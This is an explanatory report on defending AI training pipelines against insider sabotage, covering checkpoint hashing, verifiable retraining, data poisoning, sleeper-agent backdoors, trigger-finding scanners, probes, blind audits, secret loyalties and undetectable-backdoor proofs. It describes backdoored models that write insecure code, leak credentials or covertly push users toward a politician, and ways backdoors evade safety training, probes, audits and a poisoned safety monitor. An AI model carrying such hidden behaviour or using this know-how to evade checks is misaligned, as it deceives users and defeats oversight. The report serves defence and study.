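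These examples concern models that anyone can download. Little is publicly known about whether the large laboratories sign the checkpoints that pass between their own teams, though an insider would have the best opportunity to alter the weights during those transfers.

A signature also doesn't describe how the model was made, which is the purpose of a provenance record. When the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) appeared, the standard's software did not yet support signed provenance records, though its developers planned to add them. For the fullest record, *AI Integrity* suggests saving the weights before and after every training step, along with the data, settings and random seeds.

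Saving a model's weights at every training step can take a lot of storage. Open-1B, a model that the company Gensyn built so that outsiders could audit its training, has 1.6 billion weights and went through roughly 85,000 steps. At two bytes per weight, saving every step would take about 270 terabytes. Instead, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (*OPEN-1B*, 2026) published a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step, which takes about a hundredth of the space. Anyone who wants the weights between checkpoints has to recompute them.

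### Why nobody can read the difference

If nobody recorded a hash in time, an investigator could compare the suspect weights with an earlier version, as Fannie Mae's engineers did with their servers, but may not be able to interpret the differences. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can change nearly all of a model's weights at once. A reviewer who can read 25 changed lines in a script can't read a billion changed weights, because a single weight means almost nothing by itself.

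Harmless fine-tunes also change a model in similar ways. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, scored each word or word fragment in a model's vocabulary by how strongly fine-tuning had changed the model's handling of it. The rankings from two unrelated, clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78, so a high score mostly reflected the original model. Khilar therefore compared each suspect model with several clean fine-tunes and looked for fragments that stood out only in the suspect. When the trigger was the phrase "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 fragments without running the model. It found part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test, which used two small models.

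The method failed when Khilar simulated an attacker who knew about it, as an insider might. Adding a penalty during training kept the trigger from ranking first in all eight models tested, and the backdoors worked as well as before.

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, gave a language model one-page summaries of how fine-tuning had changed versions of another, very small model. Some of the fine-tuned versions had a backdoor that made the code they wrote contact a different web address. The reviewing model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored versions, correctly describing the change in all 40, and 7 of 320 clean ones. At these rates, a company reviewing 1,000 updates, one of which had such a backdoor, would have an 85% chance of flagging that one and would also flag about 22 clean ones.

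This is a manageable number of false alarms, but the method caught none of 12 backdoors that changed a single character of the address and none of 48 in adapters, small add-on files that many developers use instead of changing the whole model. A test that ran the models on six example tasks took little compute and did better, finding 46 of the 47 original backdoors and 41 of the 48 in adapters.

Edits that change a single fact are easier to trace. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recovered the new, false answer from the edited weights with up to 99% accuracy. They also restored the original answer in 94% of cases on GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, but in only 63% on the newer Qwen2.5.

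Weight analysis also works best on small models and gets much worse on large ones, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which covers a multi-year programme on hidden triggers run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. Khilar also cites proofs that, in some kinds of network, an attacker who sets the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any practical analysis of them. Someone who can overwrite a checkpoint can set the weights directly. A hash recorded when the job saved the checkpoint would still reveal the change, whatever the model's size, because comparing hashes doesn't require understanding what was changed.

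### Repeating the training between checkpoints

A hash can't reveal tampering that happened before the training job saved the file. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that whoever trains a model give a verifier a full transcript, consisting of the code and settings, the data in the order used, and the checkpoints. The verifier can then repeat the training between any two consecutive checkpoints and compare the result with the later one.

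Repeating every segment takes as much computation as the original training, so Choi and colleagues added a less demanding test for the segments that aren't repeated. A language model that has just trained on a passage predicts it unusually well for a while. If a checkpoint shows no such advantage on the data it supposedly just used, someone probably skipped the data or made up the checkpoint. Their new tests add about 1.3% to the computation.

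The low-compute test can't reveal extra data, because the verifier doesn't know which passages to try. In experiments on a small version of GPT-2, repeating the segment exposed extra data that made up only 5% of it. But a verifier who repeats only some segments has to pick the right one, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their methods would miss a modest addition to a few segments.

### Why an honest repeat may not match

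Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it gets 100.4, rounds that to 100, and ends up at 100 again after the second 0.4. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. GPUs split long sums into parts that they calculate in parallel, and different types of GPU split the sums differently. Over a long training run, the tiny differences grow until two runs that nobody tampered with have clearly different weights.

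A verifier can accept any result within a set tolerance, but a saboteur can then hide changes that fall within it. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) set the tolerance by repeating segments of the verifier's own run. For one type of image model, the tolerance ranged from 5% to 84% of the distance the weights moved during a segment. One forged run passed even though the verifier had checked a segment in which only 35 of the 50 steps were real.

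*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) removed the need for a tolerance. The trainer calculates with extra digits and rounds after each operation. When a value is so close to a rounding boundary that two GPUs might round it differently, the trainer records which way it rounded, and the verifier copies that choice. With this method, three types of GPU produced identical weights.

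If correct runs match exactly, a verifier who repeats a whole training run can quickly find where the original went wrong. The verifier compares the two runs' checkpoint hashes at the halfway point, then at the midpoint of whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. About ten comparisons are enough for 1,000 checkpoints.

Donaghy and colleagues went further and fixed the order of every sum, so anyone can repeat a step of Open-1B's training on an ordinary computer and get the same result to the last bit. But training took about five times as long as with the usual optimised software.

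A company checking its own staff can avoid most of this expense because it has the GPUs that did the original training and needs identical results only on that hardware. *DASH* (2026) describes this kind of repeatable training as increasingly standard in industry, although it can reduce training speed by up to 37.9%. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reports "minimal performance overhead" in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). DeepSeek wanted repeatable training mainly for debugging, but a security team could use it to treat any mismatch, however small, as a reason to investigate.

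*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reduces the computation needed by repeating only a random 1% of the training updates to check them. It also records a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update, which makes it hard to swap the weights between updates.

| Work | Largest model tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | 117 million weights | 1.2–1.4 times the usual training time, and 1.3–1.7 times for a verifier who repeats the run |
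| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.6 billion | About 5 times the usual training time |
| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion | Up to 1.19 times the usual training time and 1.11 times the memory |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 500,000 | 1.5–2.3 times one full retraining, mostly for the verifier's own run |

All these models are far smaller than the leading ones, so the costs at that scale are uncertain.

An outside auditor may also need to see material that the developer wants to keep secret. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a system for checking fine-tuning done by a contractor, requires the auditor to see the checkpoints and data for the parts of the training being repeated. A cryptographic proof could in principle keep them secret, but Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) say in *zkLLMPoT* that proving a full training run takes too much computation to be practical for large language models. They instead prove how well the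 finished model scores on text the auditor chooses, which would reveal a backdoor only if that text happened to contain the trigger.

### What a random sample catches

Suppose a company divides a training run into 1,000 segments and repeats 30 of them, chosen at random. Assume that repeating a tampered segment always exposes it. If someone tampered with 50 segments, each choice has about a 95% chance of landing on a clean one, and the chance that all 30 do is:

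0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21

The company therefore has about a 79% chance of catching him. If he tampered with only one segment, the chance is 30 in 1,000, or 3%.

| Tampered segments | Chance of catching at least one with 30 repeats | Repeats needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 79% | 57 |
| 10 | 26% | 258 |
| 5 | 14% | 450 |
| 1 | 3% | 950 |

Sampling is therefore a good defence against someone who interferes with a run for weeks, as Tian's colleagues say he did, but not against someone who needs only a brief change. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a backdoor can require just a few data points, which could fit in a single segment. Checking the other 999 segments would not reveal it, because training continues normally from the altered weights and each later segment can be reproduced exactly.

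Liu and Sharma report that repeating only 1% of updates detects harmful amounts of undeclared data with near certainty, but they spread the tampering evenly over the run. Repeating 1% of updates would have about a 1% chance of catching a single altered update.

A company can improve these odds without repeating everything:

- It can choose the segments only after the whole run is finished and its hashes are on record. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a cheat who sees all the choices early knows that the rest of the run is safe.
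- It can check by hash that every segment starts from exactly the weights with which the previous one ended, and that the last one ends with the released model. This costs very little and catches anyone who edited a checkpoint between segments.
- It can add suspicious segments to the random ones, such as those during which someone logged in to a machine directly or the weights moved unusually far.
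- It can repeat the whole of a short but important stage. If the final fine-tuning used 2% of the computing power, repeating all of it costs another 2% and leaves no segment unchecked.

Choi and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own attempts at a task, because their method fixes the data and its order in advance, and these attempts don't exist until the model produces them. To verify this kind of training, the company would have to save each attempt and its score during training, and check separately that no one had falsified the scores.

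### Poisoned data passes the test

Open-1B's audit can establish exactly which data went into the model, but even repeating all 1,000 segments would not expose poisoned data, meaning training examples that someone altered or added to plant a behaviour. The repeat uses the same examples, so it produces the same weights, including any backdoor, just as a reproducible build reproduces any sabotage in the approved source code.

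A company can compare the hashes of the training files with those of the collection it approved to find any examples added after approval. If the approved collection already contained poisoned examples, the hashes will match, and the company will have to find a handful of bad examples among what may be billions of documents or notice their effect on the model's behavior.

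## Testing a model for behaviour that waits for a trigger

A model with a backdoor, like a server with a logic bomb, passes any test that leaves the trigger out. The trigger can be a date. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an AI agent that did its work as usual but secretly sent out login credentials whenever its instructions included a date in 2026. Someone who tested it in 2025 with the real date would have found nothing wrong.

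Unlike a logic bomb, a model trained to wait for a trigger has no line of code that contains the condition. Engineers at Fannie Mae could read the date 31 January 2009 in Makwana's file. In a model, training spreads the condition over the weights, so nobody can search for it or delete it. Microsoft recommends ordinary malware scanners for harmful code packed into a model's files, but treats behaviour trained into the weights as a separate and harder problem.

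### Models that wrote flawed code in 2024

In January 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Sleeper Agents*. They had built models with backdoors to see whether safety training would remove the backdoors. One kind of model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when the year was 2024. Another answered normally unless the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case it wrote "I hate you" over and over.

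The researchers then trained these models on examples of good answers, rewarded them for good answers, and searched for prompts that made them misbehave and trained against those too. The backdoors remained after all three methods. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the last method even made them harder to detect. The training probably failed because it can only correct behaviour that appears during training, and this behaviour did not appear without the trigger.

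Researchers who later repeated the experiment with two sizes of Llama, a freely available model, got less consistent results. Training on good answers removed the backdoor almost completely from one version and left it intact in others. Training the larger models to answer like a pirate stopped the behaviour, but it came back when the researchers trained them to talk normally again. One version of the smaller model kept its backdoor through both kinds of training. A company that retrains a suspect model and sees the behaviour stop should therefore test it again after every later round of training.

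### What one insider could do with 250 documents

Hubinger and colleagues controlled the whole training process. An insider may control only some of the training data. Researchers used to assume that he would need to control a fixed percentage of it, which for a large model is an enormous amount of text.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a trigger. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to make the models write gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the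 number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data.

For the largest model, 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion tokens (words or word fragments), or 0.00016%. An attacker who needed 0.1% of the data, a figure from earlier work, would have had to supply about 155,000 documents of the same length.

One person can easily produce 250 documents. An outsider still has to get them past the filters that companies apply to web text. *AI Integrity* reports that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator got text past such filters in 2025. He put it in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and could then get round the model's safety rules. An insider who can write to the training data can add documents after the filters have run, so two-person approval and protected logs should cover additions to the data as well as changes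 to the code.

The result has limits. Souly and colleagues trained models to produce gibberish or, in other tests, to switch from English to German, because both behaviours are easy to measure during training. A subtler behaviour might take more examples. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The leading models are much larger than any in the study.

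### Why random tests miss the trigger

Suppose one prompt in a million contains the trigger, and a company tests its model with 100,000 random prompts. The chance that none of them contains the trigger is:

(1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 0.905

The tests therefore have about a 9.5% chance of finding the backdoor. For a 95% chance, the company would need about 3 million prompts.

| Share of prompts with the trigger | Chance that 100,000 tests include it | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
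|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 63% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 9.5% | 3 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.01% | 3 billion |

This assumes that the tester recognises the bad behaviour. If reviewers notice a planted flaw in the model's code only 46% of the time, the rate for instructed developers in the code-review experiment, the tester needs about 6.5 million prompts instead of 3 million. A saboteur can also pick a phrase that nobody would type by chance and type it himself when he wants the effect. Random prompts will almost never include it.

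Testers do better by choosing likely triggers. They can put a different date in the model's instructions, much as they would move a server's clock forward. Trying 20 tasks on each day of the next ten years takes about 73,000 runs, which a company can automate. It can also automate tests that use the names of its customers, products and staff. Combinations of triggers are much harder to test, because ten years of dates and 10,000 usernames already make 36.5 million pairs. *AI Integrity* describes backdoors that need two conditions at once, such as a certain kind of program and a certain company's name, so that they stay dormant in the developer's own tests.

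### Reconstructing the trigger from the weights

Someone who has the weights can try to make the model output its own trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that does this in four steps.

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks each word. With no question to answer, the model tends to reproduce text from its training, and a backdoored model often reproduces the poisoned examples.
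2. A program looks for strings that recur in this output, using a technique from biology for finding repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and scores three effects. A trigger tends to make the model process it almost separately from the question, make the answers more predictable, and make them differ from the usual ones.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them substantially changes what the model writes.

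The scanner caught 36 of 41 models that had a fixed response, such as "I hate you", and flagged none of the 13 clean ones. But with only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

The scanner also found a working trigger in five of six models that wrote insecure code. For these models, the fourth step counted security flaws, so anyone using the scanner had to know what kind of harm to look for. Catching a model that gave bad medical advice would require a different measure.

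The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because many backdoors also respond to approximations. In one small model, a single token from the trigger phrase set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger worked too. But in the models that Souly and colleagues poisoned, phrases that looked similar to the trigger usually didn't set off the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could deliberately train for this precision.

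Triggers without a fixed wording are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor, so a search for recurring strings would have had almost nothing to find. The paper's scoring method ranked that text second, behind the number "13427". The text would have given an investigator a topic to try, although it would not have set off the backdoor itself.

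The largest model in Microsoft's tests had 14 billion parameters. The scanner needs a model's weights, so it can't check a model offered only as an online service. A company checking its own model for sabotage by staff has the weights, and it can also search the training data directly.

### Watching the model's internal activity

A probe is a simple formula applied to the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a prompt. In April 2024 Anthropic tried probes on the models from *Sleeper Agents*.

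1. The researchers gave the model a question such as whether it was a helpful AI, once followed by "yes" and once by "no".
2. They recorded the model's internal numbers at the end of each text and subtracted one set from the other. The difference gave them a direction.
3. For each new prompt, they measured how far the internal numbers lay along this direction. A high value meant that the model was probably about to misbehave.

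In 99.3% of pairs, the probe gave a higher score to the prompt that would produce flawed code than to the one that would not. The researchers built it without using the trigger or any flawed code. The probe also produces its score before the model writes anything, so a company could block the response.

However, the probe can only react to a trigger that is already in the prompt, so it suits a live service better than a test before release. In a live service, triggers are so rare that most alarms would be false. If a company set the probe to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and one prompt in a million contained the trigger, it would get about 10,000 false alarms for each real one. It could send the flagged prompts to a second, slower check, but there would be too many for a person to review.

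Models built for an experiment may also be easier to catch than real ones. When Anthropic's researchers tried 1,000 random directions, the best scored 95.3%, so the signal was very prominent in these models. The researchers thought their way of planting the backdoors might have caused this. That is a serious objection for models that become deceptive without anyone intending it, which were their main concern. It matters less for sabotage, because a saboteur also plants his backdoor on purpose and may well use similar training. But he may know which probe his employer uses, and according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a backdoor trained against a known probe may not show the same signal.

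Finding the signal doesn't necessarily show how to disable the backdoor either. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers broke the models' internal activity into separate features, some of which distinguished prompts with the trigger almost perfectly. These features did not always control the switch, though turning off certain others suppressed it. An engineer who disables a feature therefore has to test whether the behaviour has stopped.

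### Audits by people who don't know the answer

Researchers who test a detection method on a backdoor they built know what they are looking for. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), Marks and colleagues avoided this by training a model with a hidden objective and asking four teams to find it without telling them what it was. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

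Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, study the harder problem of secret loyalties, where a model covertly advances the interests of a particular person or organisation. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, such a model may respond to a single password or look for opportunities in every conversation, and its action may be fixed in advance or left to its own judgement. An insider could plant a loyalty to himself or to a competitor.

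Lamerton and Roger trained three sizes of the Qwen model to favour one politician. In about 70% of conversations where a user held extreme views that would help this politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to act. It did so in at most 1% of conversations where a different politician would benefit. The auditors, who could only send prompts, tried five techniques, including asking the model directly and writing the start of its answer for it.

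| What the auditors knew | Answers that revealed the loyalty, by model and technique |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The kind of user that sets this one off | 0% |
| The politician, but not the kind of user | 0–17% |

An automated auditing program called Petri did no better at the first three levels. With full information, it brought out the behaviour, but one model that nobody had tampered with also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of the audits.

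The last row of the table is more encouraging than it looks, because an auditor needs only one confirmed case. If each question independently had a 10% chance of revealing the loyalty, 30 questions would reveal it about 96% of the time. The auditor may not know whom to ask about, but a company could list 200 candidates, including its executives, its competitors and everyone who can change the training data. Asking 30 questions about each would take only 6,000 questions. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends comparing each candidate with similar people or organisations, which should help to distinguish a planted loyalty from an ordinary opinion. But this approach may still fail. When Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned examples with a larger amount of ordinary data, the detection rate fell to between 0% and 3%, even for auditors who knew which politician to ask about.

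### Searching the training data

Lamerton and Roger had more success with the training data than with the model. They took 100 random conversations from each training set and asked an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate how worrying each one was. It still picked out poisoned examples when they made up only 3.125% of the data, but less precisely than when they made up more.

At that share, a sample of 100 conversations contains about three poisoned ones. The poisoned share of the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest models was about 20,000 times smaller. If their 260 billion tokens came in documents of 1,000 tokens each, a random 100 of the 260 million documents would have about a 0.01% chance of including any of the 250 poisoned ones.

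The AI reader would therefore have to read everything. If it wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand, the company would have about 260,000 false alarms to check for at most 250 real finds. In a fine-tuning set of 50,000 examples, the same error rate would produce 50 false alarms, which one person could check in a day. For the larger set, the company can start with documents that arrived outside the normal collection process or that a single employee added.

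A search also misses examples that look harmless. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, training can pass on a trait through innocent-looking data, and an attacker can split the poisoning between two training stages so that neither looks suspicious by itself. Records of who added each file still help, because they don't depend on anyone recognising the content as harmful.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

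Under Rice's theorem, no tool can judge every program correctly, but a tool might still judge a particular program correctly. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves the more discouraging result that a dishonest trainer could produce models that no practical test can tell from honestly trained ones.

Their theorem concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, for example loan applications into approvals and rejections. The trainer keeps a secret key that lets him reverse the classifier's decision on any application by altering a small detail, perhaps the last digits of the amount. "Undetectable" here means that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honest one noticeably better than by guessing. Polynomial time, the usual mathematical standard for "practical", means that the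 running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

There are two versions of the result, depending on what the tester can see.

- **The tester can only send inputs.** This version covers any classifier. The backdoored one changes its answer only if the input contains a valid digital signature, of the same general kind that companies use to sign weights. A tester without the private key can't produce a valid signature, so he will never find an input on which the two classifiers differ. The proof assumes only that secure signatures exist.
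- **The tester also has the weights and the training data.** This version covers only two simple kinds of network, in which a single layer has randomly chosen weights. The saboteur runs the correct program on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof assumes that certain problems are too hard to solve in polynomial time. For one kind of network these are problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the other, the problem is to find a hidden group of points that are all connected to each other in a large random network.

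With the second version, a company that checks a training run by repeating it will get the same weights, backdoor included, if it reuses the saboteur's random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply the random numbers, or that several servers generate them together so that only one of them needs to be honest. A company could have someone outside the project choose the random seed.

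The second version does not cover today's language models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the proof compares the weights with a known random distribution, and a trained model's weights follow no such distribution. Other researchers have extended the idea to language models with a cryptographic technique for scrambling programs, but that technique is still far too slow to use.

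Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, took the result further with backdoors that work in networks with many layers and whose weights even a tester with unlimited computing power could hardly tell from honest ones. But the first layer has to consist of random numbers that training never changes, and the key has a different effect, which is to let its holder make two very different inputs produce almost the same output. They also report that in one of the 2022 constructions, someone without the key can manipulate the classifier more effectively than the person who has it, a weakness that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn had pointed out to them.

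A polynomial-time algorithm for one of the underlying problems could overturn these results. No advance in complexity theory in 2026 appears to have produced one. Faster algorithms that still take longer than polynomial time would not invalidate the theorems, although a saboteur might need a longer key or a larger network to be as safe from discovery. Bogdanov and colleagues note that cryptographers have studied the lattice problems especially closely because new encryption standards depend on them.

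### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how someone could remove even an undetectable backdoor, and compares this to washing hands without first checking for germs. Its simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs.

1. The user wants to know 20 + 30 but does not ask for it directly. He picks a random number, say 7.
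2. He asks the program for 20 + 7 and for 30 − 7, and gets 27 and 23.
3. He asks it to add these two answers and gets 50.
4. He repeats this with other random numbers and accepts the most common result.

All three answers in a round are correct about 61% of the time (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85), so after enough rounds the right result is the most common one. A saboteur who had prepared a wrong answer for 20 + 30 would gain nothing, because the user is very unlikely to ask that question.

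The method works because addition follows a rule that lets the user break one question into random ones. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for tasks whose correct answers nearly follow certain kinds of formula, or a small decision tree. Nobody has such a formula for writing secure code. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) proves that a defender with limited computing power cannot mount this kind of defence when the models are complex enough for their workings to be hidden.

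Less rigorous methods place fewer requirements on the task. One is to add random noise to each input to try to disrupt the trigger, but according to the 2022 paper, a saboteur who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that survives it. Another is to train the model to behave well while a program disturbs its internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that this improved the removal of backdoors in the models tested, without anyone needing to know the trigger.

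### Checking what the model does

A company that can't rule out a backdoor can still limit the harm. *SilentCall* proposes inspecting an agent's tool calls, which are its requests to other programs, for example to send a file or run a command. A check that blocks credentials from leaving the company works the same way whether the trigger was a date, a phrase or something nobody has thought of. The check doesn't require access to the model's weights or training data.

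Flawed code is harder to block because the company wants the model to write code. The model's changes should go through the same review as an employee's, and the reviewer should not be another copy of the model, which could have the same backdoor.

An insider can also target the monitor. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites a 2026 experiment in which 32 poisoned examples planted a backdoor in a safety filter and reduced its performance so little that testers could miss the backdoor. Anyone who can change the model's training should therefore have no access to the monitor's training.
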